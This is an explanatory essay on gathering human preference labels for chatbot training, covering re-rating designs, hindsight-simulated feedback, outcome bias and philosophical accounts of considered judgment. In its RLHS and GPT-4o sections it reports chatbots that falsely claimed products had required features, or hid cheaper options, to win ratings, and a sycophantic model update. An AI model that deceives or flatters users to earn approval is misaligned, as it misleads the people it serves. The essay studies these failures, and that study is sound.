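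Software can correct for some biases that people struggle to correct in their heads. Suppose a rater has no real preference between two letters but picks the one on the left 60% of the time. If every second look keeps the same layout, the letter on the left will get about 60% of the labels however often the rater reconsiders. If the second look swaps the sides, each letter will average 50% across the two looks, even if the rater never notices the bias.

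### Hiding or showing the earlier answer

Blind re-rating and prompted revision differ in how much they expose raters to each of these failures.

| Failure | Blind re-rating | Prompted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Defending an answer they never gave | The screen makes no claim about what the rater chose | Possible if the record is wrong, especially if only one answer is visible |
| Choosing whatever is easiest to explain | A risk only if the form asks for reasons | A greater risk, because a question about a conflict invites an explanation |
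| Justifying an earlier choice | Weaker once the rater has forgotten the choice | Stronger, because the rater sees the choice and may feel responsible for it |
| Keeping a bias from order or wording | Remains unless the software changes the order or wording | Remains, and the earlier answer may reinforce it |

Blind re-rating looks safer on all four counts, but a rater who answers afresh can make a new slip, and cannot tell the developer that the earlier answer was the mistake. In Breig and Feldman's slider experiment, people revised less when they saw their earlier choice, but some may have been defending it.

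Whether a second look helps depends as much on the task as on the screen. People who compared the pairs of flats chosen for disagreement saw mistakes that they could then correct. The jam tasters were asked to explain their judgments but were given no new facts. A second look is therefore most likely to help when it gives the rater something to check, such as the tenancy law behind a deadline, and most likely to harm when the rater has to defend a matter of taste.

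A developer could also combine the two methods by asking raters to answer again without seeing their first answer, then showing it to them only if the two differ. Both answers would be the rater's own, so keeping one would mean admitting the other was wrong. None of these experiments tested that sequence on AI answers.

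## What changes when raters judge after seeing the consequences?

A rater who judges the two letters to the landlord straight away has to predict how the landlord will respond. With hindsight feedback, the rater instead sees a real or simulated outcome before judging.

### A rating as a forecast

People mostly want advice for its results, so a rating given straight after the advice is partly a forecast of those results. The forecast depends heavily on what the chatbot has just written, so training a chatbot to earn high ratings can teach it to give better advice or to make people expect too much from its advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

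Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, illustrate the problem with a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. None of the shop's three televisions is 8K, but the shopper doesn't have their specifications and asks a chatbot that does. A chatbot trained on immediate judgments answered that two of the televisions were 8K, while one trained on hindsight feedback answered that none were.

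Liang and colleagues give a shopper who buys nothing a utility of 0 and one who buys an unsuitable item a utility of −1. For a suitable item, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions are suitable and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the other gives 0.77.

Suppose the false answer leaves the shopper 95% sure that a television is 8K and the best buy. The shopper's expected utility is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value, the utility expected given what the user believes after the conversation. The hindsight value uses information about the world that the conversation hasn't influenced. Here it is −1, because the shopper buys a television that isn't 8K. After an honest answer, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. The false answer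 therefore scores 0.90 higher than the honest one in immediate ratings, but 1 lower in hindsight ratings.

The rater also has to see far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues calculate the largest error that a limited view can cause when comparing two chatbots:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of future steps the rater sees, the rewards are the best and worst possible in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from −1 to 1, the error could be as large as 18 when N is 0, but only 0.09 when N is 50. A shopper can learn a television's resolution the first evening, but the tenant who sent the fierce letter waited four months to get back $400.

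### Training on simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the outcome of a purchase instead of waiting for a real one. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a "world model" then supplies the result, such as a television that turns out not to be 8K. The judge compares this conversation with one from another shop only after seeing the result. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that a confident answer from the chatbot can't improve the simulated result.

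In these experiments, an AI judge, not people, gave the training feedback. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B served as the shopper, the world model and the judge. To check its judgments, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two shops' chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The AI judge agreed with the majority all ten times. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing in all ten scenarios.

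Liang and colleagues used smaller Llama models as the chatbots and trained them in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The user had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot's information listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. For each setting, they collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

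In all three settings, satisfaction rose and utility fell during training with immediate feedback. In the shop, one chatbot trained with a reward model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. On average, shoppers would have been better off if the chatbot had told everyone to buy nothing. When trained with hindsight feedback instead, the same chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.41 and an average utility of 0.18.

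Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, produced a slightly smaller gap between satisfaction and utility. With immediate feedback, satisfaction was 0.95 and utility −0.51.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested whether another chatbot, trained only on the shop, could recognise made-up answers to questions. Training with immediate feedback lowered its score from 57% to 50%, while training with hindsight feedback left it nearly unchanged at 58%.

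These hindsight results come from a version in which the judge learned about the item the shopper bought but not about the alternatives, so the chatbot could still mislead in a different way. In one example, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable models for $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot described the $950 model as the only suitable option. The shopper bought it, and the racks did adjust. The utility was 0.81 instead of 1, but the shopper had no way to know that.

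### How people rated the trained chatbots

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

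| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely indicated which chatbot was better. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher first ratings tended to get better outcomes, but there was no clear relationship for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide when a chatbot is mostly honest, but much less useful once training has made it misleading.

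The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is not very surprising, because participants had been told to insist on one feature and then learned that their purchase lacked it. They also spent no money, and the chatbots' replies were generated in advance.

More importantly, the "outcome" was a fact the chatbot already had when it answered, so a rater with the same specifications could have caught the false claim immediately. The experiment therefore supports giving raters the facts at least as much as it supports making them wait for consequences.

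### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a related problem with a real product. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

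OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted that result over the testers' doubts. Such trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they rely partly on the same kind of immediate judgment as the training and can easily miss the same problem.

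We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. But other research finds that people like agreeable answers that may not be good for them. Stanford (2026) describes a study in which AI models often affirmed users' behaviour in personal conflicts. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet still preferred the agreeable AI.

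### Ratings before and after acting on advice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude rated conversations with "disempowerment potential". Such conversations could distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions to it. The researchers used an AI model to search for this potential in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

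Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their own values received ratings well below average. Some of these users had sent a romantic interest a message drafted by Claude, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

This resembles the shopper's change of heart, but the study didn't compare two ratings from the same person. The AI model also identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, so lower ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Many people who regret sending a message will never return to the chatbot to say so. Anthropic also cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often.

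The one exception was users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, who still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Hindsight helps only if people recognise that something has gone wrong, and someone who ends a relationship because of an imaginary conspiracy may instead be grateful for the advice.

A reward model may not fully reflect users' immediate preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the average answer. Users appear to prefer such answers, but the reward model selected neither for nor against them.

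### Asking the same people again

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected two ratings from the same people in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension called BITE that asks users to rate chatbot conversations about topics such as homework, shopping and travel. If users later open an email on the same topic with similar wording, the extension shows them the old conversation and asks them to rate it again.

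Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, with an average gap of 44 hours. When their ratings changed, they mostly went down:

| Rating | Went down | Went up | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | above 0.1 |

People also rated 15 conversations as more harmful than before, and none as less harmful.

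Only the change in trust was statistically significant. With five independent measures, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing had really changed. The results may also depend on very few people, since this test would give the same p-value for clarity if only four people had changed, all in the same direction.

Some participants had good reasons for changing their ratings. Two, for example, had learned something by checking the answer. One had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague pointed out that it had been repealed. The other raised a rating after reading several research papers.

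Other changes may have had little to do with outcomes. The study had no control group that rated the conversations again without a reminder of later events. If the first ratings were close to the top of the five-point scale, ordinary wavering would also produce more falls than rises. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's tendency to be affirming. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious all along.

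In larger studies, enthusiasm sometimes fades and sometimes lasts. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had used a goal-setting chatbot gave it an average recommendation score of 6.83, compared with 4.73 in the control group. The difference shrank from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32 two weeks later.

The benefits faded less in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026). After one session with a chatbot, 61.7% of people reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group. Among those who responded a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. So a developer can't estimate what people will think later by subtracting a fixed amount from their immediate ratings.

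### Good advice with bad luck

Perhaps the fierce letter was sensible and failed only because the tenant's landlord was unusually stubborn. If so, a rater who marks the letter down because of the result is penalizing it for bad luck.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind the decision as better when the outcome was good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same bias.

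Unlike those students, a rater of AI answers often doesn't know what an answer got wrong or left out. An outcome can reveal this. If a television turns out not to be 8K, that is evidence that the answer was false rather than that the buyer was unlucky.

When luck does matter, some of it averages out. Suppose the polite letter recovers the whole deposit 70% of the time and the fierce letter 50%. Each letter goes to a different landlord, and a rater judges them only by the results. The polite letter will do better in 35% of these comparisons and the fierce letter in 15%, and the two will tie in the rest. Individual labels will often be wrong, but a reward model trained on many of them will still learn to score the polite letter higher.

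Averaging doesn't help with rare disasters, though. Suppose someone asks whether to buy insurance for $100 against a 1% chance of losing $20,000. Going without costs $200 on average, twice as much as the insurance, but it turns out better 99 times out of 100. A reward model trained on these comparisons would strongly favour going without, however many labels it had, because the labels record which choice turned out better but not by how much.

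A developer could reduce this problem by showing raters a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. We can't tell from the RLHS experiments how well that would work, because whether a television was 8K didn't depend on luck.

### Remembering a conversation

A rater who waits for an outcome also has to remember what the conversation was like. People's memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total.

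Chatbot users might make a similar mistake. Someone who spends an hour getting confused travel advice may remember the conversation fondly if it ends with a neat itinerary. None of the chatbot studies described here tested for this. But one BITE participant found it hard to reflect on long back-and-forth discussions, and others said their browsing history helped them remember what they had read and considered.

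How much this matters depends on what the conversation was for. A tenant who asks for help recovering a deposit mainly wants the money back, and can check that without remembering whether the chatbot was pleasant. But if someone asks for a bedtime story or some company, the experience itself is much of the benefit, so a rating given at the time may be more informative than one given later from memory.

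### Answers with no outcome to report

Most chatbot answers don't lead to an outcome that a developer can easily trace. BITE tracked only topics where people were likely to act on the answer, yet just 71 of 182 conversations received a second rating. An email on a related topic doesn't prove the user followed the advice, and the extension can't detect what people do in person or months later. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that even immediate feedback is scarce, with users of a coding assistant giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of turns.

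People may also be unable to tell what effect the advice had. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

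No individual participant could have discovered this, because none of them could know how they would have felt after a chat about hobbies instead. Someone whose bad month was ending anyway might sincerely credit the chatbot with the improvement.

Developers could try to infer outcomes from how users react, but small errors can have large effects. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested a shopping assistant that learned from its own apparent successes. Some of the simulated users gave up and thanked the assistant warmly, even though it had failed. In three of five runs, the system mistook one to three of these exchanges for successes on the first night and trained on them. The assistant's test scores then fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. In the other two runs, the scores reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for assistants that learned from the true outcomes.

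### Errors in simulated outcomes

Simulation can supply an outcome for every answer, but some of those outcomes will be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors need not encourage deception. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's answer, its errors don't depend on that answer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by causing them. To test a weaker simulator, they replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

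This argument works better for a television than for a letter. The chatbot can influence which television the shopper buys, but not the television's resolution, so the simulator doesn't need to read the conversation. But the simulator has to read the chatbot's letter to predict a landlord's response. The chatbot could then learn to write letters that do well in the simulation but not with real landlords, perhaps because a confident tone misleads the simulator as well as the rater.

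The simulator could also be wrong in the same way every time. If it always predicts that landlords will give in to legal threats, training will favour threatening letters even though the chatbot has done nothing to distort the predictions. A developer could look for such errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with what happened to real tenants. Even a few hundred cases might show whether it overestimates how well threats work.

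## Which judgment should count, the first or the considered one?

Hindsight can reveal that an answer was false, but no later event will tell a rater whether one letter is wittier or fairer than another. If a rater picks the fierce letter at first and the polite one after thinking about it, the developer has to decide which judgment the chatbot should learn from. The argument for the considered judgment has four steps:

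1. Training should serve what people value.
2. A person's judgment can differ from what they value because they made a mistake or lacked information.
3. Reflection removes some of these mistakes and fills some of the gaps.
4. The considered judgment is therefore better evidence of what the person values, so it should count when the two conflict.

Even if all of this is true, it gives the considered judgment only a modest advantage. Suppose a rater's first judgments match what they value 80% of the time, their considered judgments do so 85% of the time, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. Only the considered judgment is right in 17% of comparisons (0.20 × 0.85), and only the first is right in 12% (0.80 × 0.15). The considered judgment is therefore right in about 59% of the cases where the two conflict. That is a reason to prefer it, but a developer who always did so would still choose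 the wrong label in the other 41%.

### Whose values should training serve?

Raters mostly judge answers on behalf of other people. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord may need the money by Friday, or may have to deal with the same landlord for another year, and the rater doesn't know which. More thought may bring the label closer to what the rater values, but the rater still won't know what the tenant values. Reflection therefore helps more when raters and users want the same thing, such as a correct account of tenancy law, than when they would weigh the same facts differently.

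Developers also train chatbots to protect people who are neither raters nor users. For example, they might have a guideline that raters should reject any answer that reveals a stranger's home address. Even if a rater decides on reflection that revealing the address would do no harm, the developers still have good reason to keep the guideline.

### Idealised judges

Philosophers have long argued that some of a person's judgments deserve more weight than others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the term "considered judgments" for the judgments people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral sense. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the answers.

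Rawls's test concerns the conditions in which someone judges, so it doesn't always favour the later judgment. A calm rater who confidently picks a letter in ten seconds could pass it, while a rater taking a third look at the end of a long shift, whose pay depends on giving consistent answers, probably could not. Rawls expected people to revise their general principles to fit their judgments, as well as the other way round. A rater who has decided that polite letters work better may reasonably change that principle after meeting a case where the fierce one still seems right.

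In 1986, Peter Railton defined what is good for a person as what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him.

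Michael Smith made a similar argument about reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that people have reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. He also thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If he were right, it would not matter which raters a developer asked, provided they could reflect long enough.

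Lonnie's case is persuasive partly because he is wrong about a fact. Other philosophers have questioned whether an ideal adviser would have the same authority over all of a person's wants. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them. A rater who reads that three in ten landlords refuse to negotiate after a legal threat may react differently from one who watches a tenant describe such a refusal. Both raters have the information, and it is hard to say which has it in the right form.

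David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could hold all the relevant experience at once. Someone who has tried many ways of life, for example, can't know what Amish life is like for a person who has never known any other. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people might have to change character to take in so much information. If so, it is unclear why they should defer to the person they would become.

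Rosati's objection has little force against most second looks, because a rater who spends ten minutes checking tenancy law is still essentially the same person. Sobel's objection has more force, because a rater who has learned how the landlord replied can no longer judge the letters as a tenant who hasn't sent one yet. Velleman's objection applies whenever a developer gives raters new information, because someone has to decide how to present it.

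Benjamin and colleagues relied on this philosophical tradition when they asked students to reconsider their retirement investments. They assumed the revised choices were closer to what the students would prefer after full deliberation and without errors, but conceded that conditions closer to the ideal might not produce better choices. For instance, a rater may learn that the fierce letter's deadline has no legal basis without learning that this landlord ignores polite letters. If the fierce letter is better overall, that rater may be further from the right answer than one who knew neither fact.

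Benjamin and colleagues report no sign that students' choices moved one way and then back as they repeatedly reconsidered them. That is mildly reassuring about this worry, but people can also move steadily towards a wrong answer.

The same experiment suggests that the choice between first and considered judgments matters most when reflection moves most people in the same direction. If reflection only removes noise, a developer could get much the same reward model by collecting more first judgments. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that reconsideration cut the variance of random errors in students' choices by 70%, while the average willingness to take risks showed no clear change. However, the estimate assumes that consistent choices are correct, and the averages were imprecise.

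### Different routes of reflection

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that even unlimited reflection might not lead to a single answer. In one example, an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists. Before reading it, the altruist may regard this change as brainwashing, but afterwards would regard it as an insight. If there is no truth about values apart from what people would value on reflection, no further fact shows which view is correct.

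The order in which people learn things may matter too. Two people who eventually read and experience all the same things may still end up with different values if they do so in a different order. Raters face a small version of this problem. One rater might read an argument that threats make landlords stubborn and then an argument that tenants are too timid, while another reads them in reverse order and reaches a different verdict.

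The fact that people prefer their revised answers afterwards gives only limited support for considered judgments, because almost any process that changes what people value can also lead them to approve of the change. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also convince that person that their new values were right.

A developer could instead let raters choose the kind of reflection they trust. But people can be undecided about that too, and they can choose badly. Carlsmith imagines people who favour a procedure that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much. Adding a check doesn't solve the problem, because someone could ask for a check on that check. Even if ten copies of a person thought about a question for a thousand years, we could still ask why there weren't a hundred.

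Carlsmith allows that many ways of reflecting may lead to roughly the same conclusion, and developers can test whether they do. They could show some raters the argument for the fierce letter first and others the argument for the polite letter first. If both groups end up favouring the polite letter, their verdict doesn't depend on the order. If each group ends up favouring whichever letter's argument it read last, the developer has learned more about the effect of the order than about what the raters value.

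### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, an approach known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach depends on an implausible picture of the mind, in which every person has a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell.

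A 1990 experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty of deciding which judgment should count. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and could then sell it back, and their median value was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so it seems irrational for one to value the mug more than twice as highly as the other. But that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

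Their main example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct formula for weighing the two. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent option, as Joe does. He could force himself to form a fixed preference, but it would be a new one rather than one Joe had all along.

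A rater who picks whichever of two equally good jokes appears on the left may be in Joe's position. More thought might lead the rater to settle on one of them, but that wouldn't mean the rater had preferred it all along.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. A developer could then treat a rater's circular preferences as a defect without assuming that some part of the rater knows the true order. This answers the complaint about psychology, but the developer still can't tell which preference the rater should give up.

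People can also remain attracted to a choice they have rejected. Leonard Savage thought he was correcting an error when he reversed his own choice, but he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original preferences. He had revised his choice to fit a theory he accepted, whereas his first choice reflected how the gambles appealed to him. A developer who wanted to know which gamble people would enjoy might learn more from the first choice.

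Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy companies often sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and many households fail to pick the cheapest. It is safe to assume that these households would rather pay less, but there is no similarly safe assumption about whether someone would rather have cake or fruit.

### Excluding only misunderstandings

Some welfare economists therefore avoid guessing at ideal preferences. They treat choices as evidence of what people value and exclude only choices that can be shown to be flawed. The leading version, which Bernheim and colleagues describe and test, excludes a choice if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. For example, it would exclude the choice to have sugary drinks every day if the person didn't know the health risks. But no further fact can prove someone wrong if they know the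 risks and still think the pleasure is worth it.

A developer could apply the same rule to labels by asking raters what each letter says and what they expect it to lead to. If a rater had misread a letter or relied on a false belief about tenancy law, the corrected judgment would replace the first because the rater now understood the letters, not because it came later. If the rater had understood both letters on Monday and merely felt differently on Thursday, neither label would be better justified.

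This rule will miss some poor judgments, so Bernheim and colleagues compared it with two broader methods. In their main experiment, 999 people made choices such as between a certain $16 and a 50% chance of $30. In the simpler tasks, the certain sum was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble would pay on average, so someone who didn't mind risk would take the certain sum about half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time, and the researchers used the three methods to test whether this caution was a mistake.

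People filled in the chances and payments for each option to show whether they understood it. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. For the third method, pattern matching, they made similar choices with no risk. For example, the second option was 50% of $30 for certain instead of a 50% chance of $30. Taking the smaller sum is an error in these choices, so if people show the same bias here as they do with gambles, their caution about gambles might be an error too.

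| Method | How often people took the certain sum, or its risk-free equivalent | What looks like a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% if they had described the options correctly, 67% if not | Neither caution nor boldness |
| Asking about confidence | 78% if their confidence was 50 or more, 43% if it was lower | Boldness |
| Pattern matching | 76% with risk, 64% without, when about 50% would have been correct | Caution |

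An economist who relied on confidence would conclude that people should take fewer risks, while one who relied on pattern matching would conclude the opposite. A developer who used such methods to decide which labels to discard could therefore push a chatbot in either direction with the same data, depending on the method.

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with both broader methods. In a follow-up experiment, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, implied that they might have chosen badly. The other four, such as a near-tie between the options, did not.

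For gambles, people gave their highest rating to a reason that implied a poor choice in only 22% of cases. In 50%, a top reason was simply that the chosen option was risky. In the risk-free tasks, reasons that implied a poor choice got the highest rating in 52% of cases, which suggests that people do report doubts about their decisions when they have them. In another experiment, people said how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. Even with this more precise question, the figure for gambles was only 38%.

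This complicates Rawls's advice to set aside hesitant judgments. A rater may feel unsure about the polite letter because nobody knows how the landlord will respond, yet have no doubt that it is the better letter to send. Low confidence is therefore a poor reason to discard a rater's answer, though it may be a good reason to ask again.

Pattern matching failed for a different reason. The bias in the risk-free tasks came mainly from people who mistakenly thought those tasks involved risk. When the experiment made it clearer that these tasks had no risk, the bias became much weaker, but people remained just as cautious about gambles.

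Checking whether people understood the options worked better but still missed many errors. In the risk-free tasks, people who had described the options correctly chose the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, but about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose descriptions were correct. Some people also contradicted themselves by taking a gamble when the certain sum was higher than the gamble's average payout, but taking the certain sum when it was lower. Only 25% of these reversals involved a mistaken description.

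Bernheim and colleagues would rather fail to exclude a poor choice than wrongly exclude a sound one. They are mainly thinking of governments, which may use evidence of poor choices to justify taxes or bans that override what people choose. Replacing a label takes away nobody's freedom, so a developer could reasonably act on weaker evidence. But the developer should not assume that every inconsistency comes from misunderstanding, since misunderstanding did not explain most of the reversals in this experiment.

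### The case for the first judgment

Many users read an answer once, as a rater does on a first look. A parent who asks for a bedtime story, for example, probably wants one that a child will enjoy on a single hearing. A rater who reads two stories three times each may come to prefer the subtler one, even though it would bore most children.

The same reasoning supports the considered judgment in other cases. A tenant may reread a letter several times before sending it and then live with the result for months. A rater who picks a fierce letter in ten seconds has not judged it the way the tenant will. The choice should depend on how users will use the answer, which developers can often guess well from the prompt.

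First judgments also give the developer less influence over the result. In a second look, someone has to choose which comparisons to reopen, what new information to show, and when the rater has thought for long enough. Each choice can affect the rater's final judgment, even if everyone involved is honest. But the chatbot's answers can sway a first judgment too, because the chatbot may have learned to sound convincing. The shoppers who gave high ratings to false claims about televisions were misled in their first judgments.

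The argument for counting the first judgment is strongest in matters of taste. If a rater finds one poem more moving than another and can't say why, there may be no deeper fact about which poem the rater really prefers. A second judgment would be another reaction, affected by mood, familiarity and whatever the rater had read in between. A developer who wants more reliable results can ask more people for their first reactions, without treating a rater's later reaction as a correction.

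### Four comparisons

Suppose a user asks whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. One answer is a lively paragraph that says yes, and the other is a short sentence that says no. A rater picks the lively one, then looks up the question and switches to the short one. The considered judgment should count here because it is correct. If the rater had first picked the right answer and then talked themselves out of it, the first judgment should count. A developer who can check the fact doesn't need to defer to either judgment.

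When a rater compares two jokes about a cat, the first judgment is the better one to count. Jokes depend partly on surprise, so a rater who rereads one is no longer in the same position as a user seeing it for the first time. The rater may then favour the more cleverly constructed joke over the one that made them laugh. But raters should still be able to change a label if they misunderstood a joke, for example because they missed a pun or didn't know that a word was a slur.

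Suppose a man of 60 has had tightness in his chest for an hour and asks an AI model whether it could be indigestion. One answer calmly recommends an antacid, and the other tells him to call an ambulance. A rater may prefer the calm answer until a doctor explains that the man could be having a heart attack. The considered judgment should clearly count here, because the rater first judged without a fact that the man would care about more than tone.

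Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to accept a treatment that would add three months of life but cause constant nausea. A doctor can correct a rater's beliefs about the treatment, and those corrections should count. But neither the doctor nor the rater can know how this patient weighs time against comfort. If the rater reflects for an hour and decides that three months are worth the nausea, that decision still reflects the rater's own preferences, so it gives the developer little reason to train the chatbot to recommend the treatment to everyone.

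The last comparison concerns whether it is wrong to eat meat. One answer argues firmly that it is, and the other sets out the main arguments on both sides. A rater might first prefer the firm answer, then read several objections and switch. If the rater had relied on a false claim about how farms treat animals, the revision corrects a mistake. Otherwise the change may depend on which arguments the rater read and in what order. Order can influence even professional philosophers' judgments.

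If raters who reflect in different ways still disagree about a moral question, the developer can't settle it by choosing the later labels. It has to decide how its chatbot should handle moral disagreement, and it should present that decision as its own policy. It would be misleading to describe the judgments raters reach through one way of reflecting as what people really think.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

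OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both distinguish what users want immediately from what might serve them better. These are instructions for chatbots, not rules for handling raters' labels, but they show how two developers approach the same conflict.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

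*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with reflection. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, rather than aim for immediate approval. For example, the model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat a prediction that the user would change their mind as the user's decision.

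Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. He also complains that many examples in the new version have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. A difficult case might be a user who has ignored three warnings about the angry email and now wants help making it angrier.

Anthropic describes the constitution for its model Claude as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. According to *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, under the constitution Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now. The constitution also allows for reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

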